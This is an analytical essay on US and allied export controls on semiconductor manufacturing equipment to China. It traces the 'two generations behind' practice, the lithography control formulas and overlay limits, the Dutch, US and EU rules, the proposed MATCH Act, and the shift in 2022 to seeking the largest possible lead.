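MOCVD machines were the only chip-making equipment on Wassenaar's Sensitive List. If they were already listed in 1998, Germany had to report the sale to the other members but was free to make it. A senior Wassenaar official told GAO that the only realistic way to relieve the pressure to approve such sales was a "no undercut" rule, under which members honour one another's refusals. Reinsch told the Senate hearing that the other members would never accept a stronger remedy, a veto, and that the United States might not like one either, since Russia could then block American exports to partners in Asia and the Middle East.

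The Defense Department objected that GAO was using the wrong kind of case, because "generations" apply to silicon digital chips and compound semiconductors have no such sequence. The objection is correct. Officials refused Emcore because of who the buyer was, as the written regulations allowed, and not because the machine was too new. The sale is therefore not evidence about the two-generations practice, though it is good evidence that one member acting alone could not keep a tool from a Chinese buyer when another member made it.

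The second lost sale GAO confirmed did involve silicon. In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine from ETEC, a Californian company, for making masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. The machine was for 0.35 micron chips, well behind the state of the art. The American licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic in Sweden, so ETEC lost the sale and China was not held back. Commerce later approved a more advanced ETEC machine, for 0.25 micron chips, for SMIC.

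GAO could confirm only these two of the six cases that the equipment makers' trade association supplied, and it judged that refusals had not done the industry major economic harm. There is better evidence from the buyers. GAO's auditors saw a German MOCVD machine at the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing, to which the United States had refused exports. The institute was also using two gases that the United States had refused to let it have. An official there said the gases came from European and Japanese companies, but GAO did not verify this.

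### What the threshold did

Officials raised the threshold for supercomputers as machines improved. For chip-making equipment, they could leave the threshold unchanged and move the line at which they stopped approving exports. In 2001 the threshold was 0.50 micron, the two-generations line was about 0.25 and the state of the art was 0.13. Exporters needed a license for a tool between 0.50 and 0.25 micron, and they usually got it.

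This kind of control can still be useful. Officials learn who is buying what, and they can refuse a particular buyer or attach conditions. Licences for China typically stated the smallest features the factory could make with the equipment, the kinds of chips it could not make and the customers it could supply. The State Department relied heavily on these conditions in its reply and complained that GAO had assumed China's military could use the equipment freely.

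American officials in China told GAO that in five years they had made no end-use checks to see whether factories were obeying the conditions on their chip-making equipment. The Chinese government set the schedule for end-use visits, and most of those it allowed were to check fast computers that the United States had since stopped controlling. In February 2002, GAO testified that the backlog was about 700 visits. The Defense Department's argument that there was no evidence of any Chinese factory breaking its conditions was therefore weak.

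Officials could also have used the licence records to assess the combined effect of the sales. A Pentagon directive required a yearly assessment of the total effect of technology transfers on US security, but neither Defense nor Commerce had ever made one for chip technology sold to China. This omission was serious because, under the regulations, officers considered each application separately, asking whether that item would make a direct and significant contribution to China's military. GAO accepted that no single machine would, but a factory consists of many machines, and officers could approve every one without ever deciding whether China should have the factory.

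The last formal study of foreign availability dated from 1987. Companies told GAO they had not asked for another because the previous one took several years and was out of date when it appeared. They expected a prompt study to show that China could buy everything it needed outside the United States. Commerce thought a study unlikely to lead to decontrol, since all the producers were Wassenaar members. That reasoning would be fair under the Arrangement's own criteria, which concern supply from non-members. But the test in US regulations is whether a comparable item is available from a non-American source, and Aixtron and Micronic both qualify as such sources.

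The State Department made the best argument for the controls, calling it "almost axiomatic" that without them China would have obtained more advanced equipment sooner and with fewer restrictions. GAO declined to speculate, although a control should be judged against what would have happened without it. The Emcore and ETEC cases suggest that the delay was short wherever a second supplier existed. American controls may have had more effect on tools that only American companies made well, but nobody had established which tools those were. The department's claim is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

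GAO recommended that the three departments reassess their policy and write it down. It did not endorse two generations as the right gap. The departments replied that their existing practices were sufficient.

### Validated end-users

By 2008 Commerce had still made no formal study of foreign availability, but it was now gathering similar information from industry committees and public comments, and GAO accepted this as good enough. For example, Commerce had originally planned to require licences for 47 further items for military use in China. After asking for public comment, it cut the list to 31 in the final rule of June 2007, partly because buyers could get some of the items elsewhere. In July 2008 the Pentagon dropped the annual requirement to assess the total effect of transfers, a duty it had not met.

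A 2004 understanding with China allowed more end-use checks. From fiscal year 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chip-making equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them required a check after shipment. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many checks it had made, saying the number would help violators, so GAO reported only that such checks "remain limited".

In June 2007 Commerce also introduced the validated end-user programme, under which approved companies in China could receive listed items without individual licences. An applicant had to show that its business was civilian, keep records of what it received and agree to visits by US officials. A committee from several departments had to approve each company unanimously, and could revoke approval by majority vote. Commerce hoped to save exporters time and free its staff to check less familiar buyers more closely.

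The programme made approval depend mainly on the buyer rather than the machine. Once the committee had approved a company and a list of items, officials no longer judged each shipment against the state of the art, though they could still limit the kinds of chips the company made. Of the first five companies, approved in October 2007, three could receive chip-making equipment or materials: SMIC, Hua Hong NEC and the Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials, an American equipment maker. One of the five could receive MOCVD machines, the type that Washington had refused to the Hebei institute nine years before.

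The visits ran into trouble immediately because, in the month of the first approvals, China's commerce ministry forbade companies to host foreign officials for export control inquiries without its permission. The US Commerce Department fell back on the 2004 understanding, but that required a Chinese government statement for the shipments concerned, and the programme was meant to spare companies such paperwork. By September 2008 the two governments had postponed the one visit the department had requested. Few exporters were using the programme in any case. It accounted for about 6 percent of US exports of chip-making equipment to China in its first nine months, and only one of the three companies had received any equipment under it.

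GAO recommended suspending the programme until Commerce had a suitable agreement with China and written procedures for the visits. Commerce refused, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered such visits, that a special agreement was nearly complete and that procedures had to suit each company. Commerce was probably right that it had a legal way to arrange inspections. But it had called these visits critical to its long-term support for the programme, and had approved the companies before it knew whether China would let the inspectors in.

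SMIC was by then making 65-nanometre chips. In December 2007 it had licensed a 45-nanometre process from IBM, the same generation that American factories were using, and expected to start commercial production in 2009. It seems unlikely that the practice of keeping China two generations behind still applied to SMIC.

China's chip makers still depended on foreign machines. In 2006 they bought about $1.6 billion of equipment abroad and $56 million, or 3 percent of the total, at home. Chinese firms had begun to make some advanced tools, but none made lithography machines, which a factory needs to move to smaller features. The United States had no leading supplier of these machines either, since a Dutch company had bought its last competitive one in 2001. The leading makers were in Japan and the Netherlands, two of the countries that had told Washington they would sell to China regardless.

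## Lithography machines: how one formula decides what is controlled

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. It shines light through a mask, shrinks the image with lenses and projects it onto a light-sensitive coating. The factory develops the coating like a photograph, which washes parts of it away, and etches the wafer where it is bare. Then it coats the wafer again and prints the next pattern, repeating the process dozens of times. Good etching machines can't fully make up for a coarse image, so the lithography machine largely determines how small a factory can make the parts of a chip.

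Few companies make lithography machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only one that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). It also leads the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which use 193 nm light. Its main competitor in DUV is Nikon of Japan.

### Wavelength, aperture and a constant

Entry 3B001.f.1 of the dual-use list of the EU (2025) follows the Wassenaar text. It covers any machine for exposing wafers whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. It also covers machines with longer wavelengths if they can print a "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF) of 45 nm or less. The exporter calculates this size as

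MRF = (wavelength in nm × K) ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics collect, and a larger one gives a finer image. K stands for everything else that affects the image, such as the mask, the coating and the angle of the light. Engineers can lower it with effort, but ASML, which uses the same equation, gives 0.25 as the physical limit. Because K depends partly on the factory, the people who write a control list have to choose a value for it, and the EU entry uses 0.35.

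The table gives the result for four kinds of machine, with typical apertures. An immersion machine has a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the aperture exceed 1, the limit in air.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | MRF at K = 0.35 | MRF at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, newest optics | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8.6 nm | 6.1 nm |
| EUV, standard optics | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14.3 nm | 10.2 nm |
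| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | 35.7 nm |
| DUV dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 72.6 nm | 51.9 nm |

An EUV machine needs a licence with either value of K, and its wavelength alone would be enough to require one. The immersion machine is not controlled at K = 0.35, because its calculated resolution is 5 nm above the threshold, but it is controlled at K = 0.25, which puts the resolution well below the threshold.

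At K = 0.35, a 193 nm machine needs an aperture of 1.50 to reach the 45 nm threshold. Water immersion can't achieve that because water's refractive index at this wavelength is only about 1.44, so the old formula exempts every water-immersion machine. At K = 0.25, the required aperture is 1.07. No dry machine can reach that, but the immersion machines used for advanced chips have apertures well above it.

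The lower constant is also closer to what factories achieve. ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), a chapter of the chip industry's technology roadmap, put the limit of a single exposure at a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 40 nm. For an immersion machine, this corresponds to a K of 0.28. Manufacturers were printing 40 nm features on machines that the control formula rated at 50 nm.

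The United States once used 0.35 too, as an older list reproduced in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories* shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) changed the constant to 0.25 from November 2023 but kept the 45 nm threshold. This has the same effect as keeping the old constant and raising the threshold from 45 to 63 nm, so coarser machines need a licence. Officials had repeatedly moved the supercomputer thresholds to release machines from control, but this change extended control to lithography machines that had been free of it for years.

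### How the Netherlands stopped EUV sales

EUV machines already required a Dutch export licence, so Washington needed no new rule to keep them out of China. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to supply a Chinese customer. American officials objected, and when the licence ran out in 2019 the Dutch government did not renew it. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits the first Trump administration with this result and calls the strategy "remarkably successful".

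The Arrangement's rules on refusals were no stronger than in 2000, when the Netherlands planned to sell to China anyway. But the Dutch government had since changed its mind, and the buyer had no other supplier, unlike in the Emcore case.

China has been trying to build its own EUV machines. According to CNAS, Reuters reported in December 2025 on a Chinese prototype that would not be commercially viable before 2030. CNAS adds that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. Chip makers elsewhere began volume production with EUV around 2019, so even if the 2030 date holds, China will be about eleven years behind in EUV. That is much longer than the three or four years officials described in 2001, but it overstates the gap in chips, because factories can make considerably more advanced chips with DUV machines than the formula suggests.

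### Multipatterning

The formula describes a single exposure, but a factory can use several to make one layer. Suppose a layer needs lines 40 nm apart, a half-pitch of 20 nm, and an immersion machine can only print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. The factory puts every second line on one mask and the remaining lines on another, so that the lines on each mask are far enough apart for the machine to print. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. With four masks it could in principle reach a half-pitch of 10 nm, about what a standard EUV machine prints in one exposure at the theoretical limit. Another method grows a thin film on both sides of each printed line and uses the film as the pattern, which also doubles the number of lines.

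This technique, called multipatterning, is older than the controls it now weakens. According to ITRS, manufacturers were already using double patterning to make 32 nm flash memory by 2011.

The extra steps take time. ASML's NXT:2050i, an immersion machine, exposes 295 wafers an hour, according to Raaijmakers in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. It finishes only about 74 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures. Each extra exposure can also ruin chips. If a hypothetical chip has ten critical layers and each exposure spoils 2 percent of the chips, 82 percent survive with one exposure per layer and 45 percent with four. Real losses vary a great deal with the factory's experience. CNAS describes the drop in yield as dramatic and says the resulting chips still do not match the best from the United States and its allies.

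These penalties make advanced chips more expensive but do not strictly limit what a factory can make. A company selling phones for profit may give up at a 45 percent yield, but a state that wants AI chips for strategic reasons may well pay the extra cost.

Multipatterning also makes the machine's alignment accuracy important. If the second set of lines lands 3 nm off target, one 20 nm gap shrinks to 17 nm and its neighbour grows to 23 nm, whereas a 1 nm error leaves gaps of 19 and 21 nm. Engineers call this error *overlay*. The control lists use a version of it called "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier.

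ASML has greatly improved overlay without improving the resolution the formula calculates. Raaijmakers gives an overlay error of 3 nm for the NXT:1950i of 2010, 1.4 nm for the later NXT:2000i and 1 nm for the NXT:2050i. All three machines have the same wavelength and aperture, so their MRF is the same, 36 nm. Officials who wanted to restrict the newest machines and leave the older ones on sale needed an overlay limit as well.

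### The national controls of 2023 and 2024

The Netherlands published its first national order on chip-making equipment, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the Staatscourant on 30 June 2023. From 1 September, ASML needed a licence to export its most advanced DUV machines, those with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the step as "country-neutral" and gives the military use of advanced chips as the reason. But the trade magazine Computable reported that the government would block exports to risky countries such as China. It also reported that some older DUV machines fell outside the order.

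At about the same time, in July 2023, Japan began to require licences for 23 more kinds of chip-making equipment, including advanced immersion lithography machines. Its rule did not name China either. The rule mattered because Nikon could otherwise have taken the orders that ASML lost.

In October 2023 the United States went beyond the first Dutch order. Its new entry covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less and added a second band, above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm. Normally a foreign product with only a small share of American parts falls outside US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed this allowance for machines in the second band, so any American part brought them under US control if the buyer meant to make advanced chips with them. The bureau exempted exports from any country that had put the same machines on its own control list.

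The Dutch government did so on 6 September 2024. The order in Staatscourant (2024) uses the same constant of 0.25 and the same 45 nm threshold as the American rule, and its overlay range, above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, is the same as the second American band. Under the US exception, this returned the decision on ASML's exports to the Dutch government. Its *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban". Officials could therefore refuse exports to a factory making advanced chips and approve exports to one making chips for cars.

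The EU followed in November 2025. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records a new lithography entry, 3B501.f, alongside the old one. The new entry uses K = 0.25 and covers only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. *Technical Proposals*, an undated paper with almost identical wording for lithography, helps explain why the EU kept both entries. It was meant to add controls to those agreed under Wassenaar "without amending or deleting" the existing text. As a result, an exporter in the EU now calculates the resolution of the same machine twice and gets 50 nm under the old entry and 36 nm under the new one.

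| Rule | K | Overlay covered | Typical immersion machines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU entry 3B001.f.1, following Wassenaar | 0.35 | No overlay test | None |
| US rule, from November 2023 | 0.25 | 2.40 nm or less | Most newer models |
| Dutch order of September 2024 | 0.25 | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Models between the newest and the oldest |
| EU entry 3B501.f, from November 2025 | 0.25 | 1.50 nm or less | The newest models only |

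Officials have not changed the overlay limits since introducing them, although the machines have kept improving. The limits also do not cap sales of older machines, and according to CNAS, 70 percent of the DUV immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024 went to Chinese buyers.

### The proposals to restrict older machines and servicing

CNAS concluded from such figures that the controls had a large loophole. The allies blocked sales of the most advanced immersion machines to everyone in China, but blocked sales of the less advanced ones only to particular companies. A restricted company could use machines it had bought earlier or illegally obtain others through an unrestricted company. CNAS wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to stop the sale of all immersion machines to China, as the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had also urged.

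It also wanted them to stop maintaining the machines already there. One expert told CNAS that ASML's machines need servicing from the company about every six months. CNAS argues that a machine might last 30 years with this servicing, but that the machines in China would degrade significantly within a year if it stopped. The one-year estimate is uncertain, since it assumes that Chinese engineers would learn little about machines they have run for a decade.

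In 2026 these ideas became a bipartisan bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, which would ban sales of all immersion machines to China, whatever their overlay. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous industry blog, reports that the version attached to the Senate's annual defence bill would also cut off servicing, and estimates that about 350 of the machines are in operation. Allies would get 150 days to align their own controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026). If they refused, Washington could turn to the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. CNAS called its use against unwilling allies "an extreme measure" but wanted to keep it available.

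Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and the company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that cites Reuters. By December ASML was also warning of knock-on effects across the chip industry, according to *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (Boero, 2026).

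CNAS had already answered the argument about Chinese development. It said that China has pursued its own chip industry for more than a decade, so new restrictions would not change its aim. They would slow the work, because China's few lithography engineers would have to choose between repairing old machines and designing new ones. This is reasonable as a point about the government's aims, but it is less convincing about the factories. CNAS itself notes that chip makers find it hard to bring new tools into production. A Chinese factory has little reason to put up with an unproven domestic machine while it can buy from ASML, but it would have a reason under a ban. SMIC is already testing an immersion machine from a Chinese start-up, Yuliangsheng. A ban would probably reduce China's output in the first years and help its toolmakers later, and nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

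A servicing ban would also make it harder for officials to enforce the controls. In 2023 a commenter doubted that the US government could know what happened to equipment after it reached China. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied, in part, that exporters usually have staff on site to help run the machines. If ASML's engineers leave, officials lose that source of information.

The allied governments object mainly to how Washington would decide. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It can already restrict some servicing, because the new EU entry covers specially designed components as well as whole machines, and the Dutch order of 2024 covers software for using the machines it lists. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies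 should agree on such restrictions through consultation.

As of early December 2026 the act had not passed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called it too broad and said it might be dropped from the defence bill, which would delay it until 2027. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to argue against it. Until Congress acts, ASML needs a licence to sell China an immersion machine with an overlay of 2.40 nm or better. It can sell older models to most Chinese factories and service the machines they have.

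## The 2022 decision to seek the largest possible lead in advanced chips

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, publicly gave up the practice of keeping China two generations behind. He was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group on technology and security. The speech was mostly about research spending, skilled immigration and alliances, with only a few sentences on export controls. According to the White House text, he described the old approach as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead". He said the strategic environment had changed, and he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

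Twenty years earlier, three government departments had told GAO that no policy of this kind existed. Sullivan confirmed that it had existed when he announced its end. US practice had already been getting stricter since 2018, and Sullivan gave that change a general aim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration mostly restricted individual Chinese firms, such as Huawei, by putting them on the Entity List, a register of foreign buyers for whom exporters need a licence. In 2020 it extended US controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology.

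In the passage on export controls, he used Russia as his example and did not mention China. He said that Western controls had forced the Russian army to use chips from dishwashers, and concluded that controls could degrade a rival's forces over time as well as prevent its progress. This is a more aggressive purpose than keeping a lead, which helps explain why the speech alarmed people used to the old policy.

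### The case for a larger lead

Sullivan gave a conclusion and only part of the argument for it. One can reconstruct the rest from the rule that the Commerce Department published three weeks later and from his own later remarks:

1. Many other technologies depend on advanced logic and memory chips.
2. Military work, including AI and weapons design, gains from more computing power.
3. China's armed forces can draw on chips that its civilian firms buy or make.
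4. A fixed distance behind may therefore no longer be safe.

Sullivan stated the first step explicitly. He called such chips "foundational" and named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as three families of technology that multiply the power of others. On the second step, he said only that advances in computing were driving military modernisation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate, to run autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. In 1998 William Reinsch had argued that computers were not a choke point, because engineers had designed the existing arsenal on slow ones. AI weakens that argument. A given weapons calculation needs a certain amount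 of computing, but AI models have generally kept improving as developers used more of it to train them, so there is no obvious speed above which faster chips would stop helping a rival.

The third step came from BIS, not the speech. BIS wrote that China spends heavily to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, a strategy known as military-civil fusion. As a result, exporters found it harder to tell which goods were for military use. Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, objects in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the strategy is vague and that every country's military draws on civilian technology. He also wrote in early 2026 that there was no evidence of any military gaining a decisive new capability from generative AI. That may be right about the benefits so far, but US officials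 had struggled for two decades to inspect buyers in China, so they had little basis for trusting a promise of civilian use.

Sullivan stated the fourth step but gave little reason for it beyond a competitor "willing to devote nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States. That is a reason to expect a lead to be harder to keep, but it doesn't explain why a lead of three or four years, if it was enough in 2001, was too small in 2022.

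One possible explanation is that officials never reliably achieved the two-generation lead they aimed for. Officials who expect some technology to get past the controls have good reason to aim for a larger lead than the country needs. Sullivan did not make this argument, though the history supports it.

The other explanation is that a few years' lead in AI may be worth more than the same lead in earlier technologies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes how this debate now centres on AI systems that could build their own successors. Anthropic and others who favour tight controls believe the first country to have such systems could gain a decisive lead. They add that the United States can slow its own work for safety only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until November, regarded such systems as one more step in normal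 AI development.

Sullivan himself has treated the question as open. An essay he wrote with a co-author, reproduced as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that some people expect rivals to copy breakthroughs quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and costlier. An extra year's lead has modest value under the first view but could have enormous value under the second. In October 2024, while still in office, Sullivan told the National War College that he had to prepare for the whole range, from an early plateau in AI to very rapid growth within the decade. Probably the best argument for a larger lead is that it insures against a small one proving inadequate. But the goal of a lead "as large as possible" sets no limit on what should be given up to get it.

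### The limit on logic factories

BIS published its rule on 7 October 2022. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, said the rule took the approach that Sullivan had previewed in his speech. BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, and did not specify how far behind it wanted to keep China. The rule also restricted AI chips and memory factories.

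The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the limit for logic chips as "non-planar" transistors of 16 or 14 nanometres or below. In an older, planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel with the controlling electrode on top. In a non-planar transistor, the electrode either covers three sides of a thin, upright channel or surrounds the channel completely. The electrode can then switch the current more cleanly, which lets engineers keep shrinking the transistor. Most manufacturers switched to non-planar transistors at about 16 or 14 nm, so the limit coincides with a change in technology that an engineer can recognise.

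Names such as "14 nm" had by then become labels for generations and no longer measured any part of the chip. If one puts them into GAO's formula anyway, the limit was

log(14 ÷ 5) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.72) = 3.1 generations

behind the 5 nm chips that the leading manufacturers were already producing. The same calculation gives 4.7 generations against 3 nm chips and 5.9 against 2 nm chips. Triolo was still complaining in 2026 that the government had kept the 16/14 nm definition. With the limit fixed, the permitted gap widens without anyone having to decide how wide it should be.

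Under the new rule, an exporter had to ask what chips the buyer's factory made, whereas officials in 2001 had asked what features the machine being sold could make. If the factory's chips were beyond the threshold, the exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that would help develop or produce chips there, even a pump or spare part that appeared on no control list. The requirement could also apply when the exporter did not know what the factory made. BIS advised exporters to get a statement from the customer and check it against any other information they had.

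BIS also reversed the default. Around 2000, the general policy was to approve applications, but those for Chinese-owned factories beyond the limit now faced a *presumption of denial*, so the exporter had to give officials a reason to approve. For factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or a partner country, officials would decide case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the owner's compliance plans. Officials therefore wanted to enlarge the lead over Chinese companies in particular, and were more relaxed about foreign companies making similar chips in China.

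The third part of the rule restricted US persons, who include citizens, permanent residents and American companies. They already needed a licence to support work on nuclear weapons or missiles, but generally only if they knew about that use. BIS now also required a licence to ship, help to ship or service even foreign items outside US jurisdiction, if this would help a factory in China make chips beyond the limit. An American engineer could no longer repair a Japanese machine in such a factory without a licence, even if the machine contained nothing American. In the Emcore case, Washington had been unable to control a German machine. The new rule still did not let it stop a foreign company from selling, but it could stop the company's American staff from helping.

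Triolo says the 2022 decision led American firms to pull their people out of Chinese factories, which left the firms knowing much less about the industry there.

BIS estimated that the factory controls would add 25 licence applications a year and the limits on US persons another five, compared with 1,600 for AI chips and the computers containing them. In the mid-2000s it had approved more than 240 licences a year for exports of chip-making equipment and materials to China. The low estimates may mean that BIS expected few factories to qualify, or that it expected exporters not to apply because they assumed they would be refused.

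### Strict rules and loose licensing

Senior officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*. *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), an alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, called the result an "effective embargo", while BIS described the changes as "targeted updates".

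The rule fell short of an embargo in its first year. Fuller (2023), in a study of chip-making equipment, describes American licensing in that period as surprisingly loose. A source close to American toolmakers told Fuller that BIS was approving many licences that its own technical standards should have ruled out. Because the rule applied factory by factory, SMIC also ordered tools for its older plants that only its advanced plant in Shanghai could plausibly use. By 2023 that plant was making 7 nm chips for a Huawei phone, about two generations more advanced than the rule's limit.

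Some of the standards were also weak. One of Fuller's interviewees alleged that industry insiders had written certain standards for etching tools so that they covered no existing machine. Fuller thinks the original rule for immersion lithography fits this description too. The old lithography formula did let immersion machines through, but its constant was years older than the rule, so this is weak evidence that anyone intended the gap.

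Fuller's evidence on licensing comes partly from a single unnamed source, but the 7 nm chips are hard to explain if officials had refused every application they were supposed to refuse. As in the 1990s, daily decisions did not closely follow the stated policy.

### What a larger lead costs the leader

Reinsch, who had once run the old policy, responded to Sullivan's speech in a CSIS column, *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*. His main complaint was that Sullivan had said nothing about the cost to American technology companies, which rely on export revenue and produce the future innovations the country needs. He feared a return to the broad controls of the Cold War. He also doubted that allies who had joined the controls on Russia in response to a crisis would join a long campaign against China.

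ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), an article published on the day of the speech, argued that bans on older equipment would hurt American firms without doing much to stop Chinese innovation. It recommended that the United States put its effort into moving the frontier forward.

Both objections rest on the fact that a lead is a difference between two positions. Suppose that with free trade both countries advance one generation every two years. Controls slow China to one every three years, but lost sales leave American firms with less money for research and slow them to one every two and a half. After 15 years, China has advanced five generations and the United States six. The lead has grown by one generation, which was the policy's goal, but American chips are a generation and a half behind where they would have been with free trade.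 Controls can therefore widen the lead while making American technology worse, and if they slow the United States more than China, they shrink the lead as well.

Sullivan's strategy partly addressed the loss of exports by putting investment at home first. He pointed to the CHIPS Act, which provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States. Public money can make up for lost exports only if it reaches the firms that lose them. Triolo emphasises that the burden falls heavily on makers of chip-making equipment, one of the few parts of the industry in which American companies still do advanced manufacturing.

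Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and calls for narrower restrictions alongside sustained investment. If that is correct, the controls gain the United States only time, and officials ought to ask what the country gives up for each year of delay.

### "Small yard, high fence"

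A policy of seeking the largest possible lead gives officials no point at which to stop adding restrictions, whereas a sliding scale lets them stop once the rival is the chosen distance behind. Any restriction that adds to the lead serves the policy's aim, so officials can judge the controls sufficient only by considering something outside the policy, such as cost or the patience of allies.

Triolo charges that nobody made that comparison, since the government did no cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls. The rule partly supports this. BIS classed it as a military and foreign affairs matter, which exempted it from the usual requirements for public comment and economic analysis. BIS invited comments only after publishing the rule and prepared no analysis of its effect on small firms. It did refer to extensive study within the government, but that study covered how advanced chips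 help China's military, which concerns the benefits of the controls and not their costs. BIS also issued a temporary licence, valid until April 2023, that let foreign companies keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere. The licence shows that officials had considered disruption, even if they published no figures for it.

The administration answered the criticism that its policy had no limits with the slogan "small yard, high fence". The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes it as strong protection for a small number of technologies critical to national and economic security. Trade in everything else could continue. The slogan limits how many technologies officials control, but not how far behind they try to keep a rival in each.

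Reinsch had used almost the same image against Sullivan, describing "higher fences around a smaller number of items" as the long-standing American policy and accusing Sullivan of abandoning it. Both men supported strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, but they disagreed about whether controls on chips could ever be that narrow.

Triolo thinks they cannot. He argues that Sullivan made the yard very large by also treating AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy as national security concerns, which drew in entire supply chains. This is only partly fair. Sullivan did call leadership in all three of his families of technology a national security imperative, but he named only chips when he asked for the largest possible lead. He introduced them with "such as", though, and controls on chips lead to further controls, because to keep a factory from making chips, officials also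 have to control its machines, the parts for those machines and the people who repair them. Triolo counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2022.

He also criticizes the government for never properly defining "advanced". He writes that nobody in the industry considered 16/14 nm advanced in October 2022, and that officials have had to keep revising their limits for AI chips. He is right that 16/14 nm was old. But a limit that always sits at the leading edge is a sliding scale, which Sullivan had just rejected, and one would expect officials who want the largest lead to set an old limit. The criticism therefore damages the "small yard, high fence" slogan more than the policy, because controls on chips several generations old cover a good deal of ordinary commerce.

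Triolo would return to a sliding scale. He suggests moving the limit for factories to 3 or 2 nm and setting up a permanent panel of industry experts to help keep it current. With a 3 nm limit, a Chinese factory could buy tools for 5 nm chips. By GAO's formula, 5 nm is 1.6 generations behind a 3 nm frontier and 2.8 behind a 2 nm one, so the gap would be close to the old two generations. As before, it would be difficult to maintain.

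### How Chinese industry read the aim

Sullivan gave no number for the lead, but Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, told a conference in Wuxi that the United States wanted to keep China at least five generations behind, according to Clarke's *US wants to keep China five generations behind in chips, says exec*. Yin said the gap had already grown from two generations to five, with China stuck at 28 or 14 nm while others worked at 3 nm. He counted 15 rounds of restrictions under Trump and Biden since 2019.

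Yin's figure of five generations is close to the 4.7 that the formula gives between 14 and 3 nm. It is too precise as an account of American intentions, since nobody in Washington had settled on five. Yin was describing the gap that a fixed limit created at that moment, and the gap would grow with each new generation abroad. He also had a commercial interest, because AMEC sells to factories that can no longer buy American tools. Oddly, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS kept AMEC on its list of validated end-users until December 2024.

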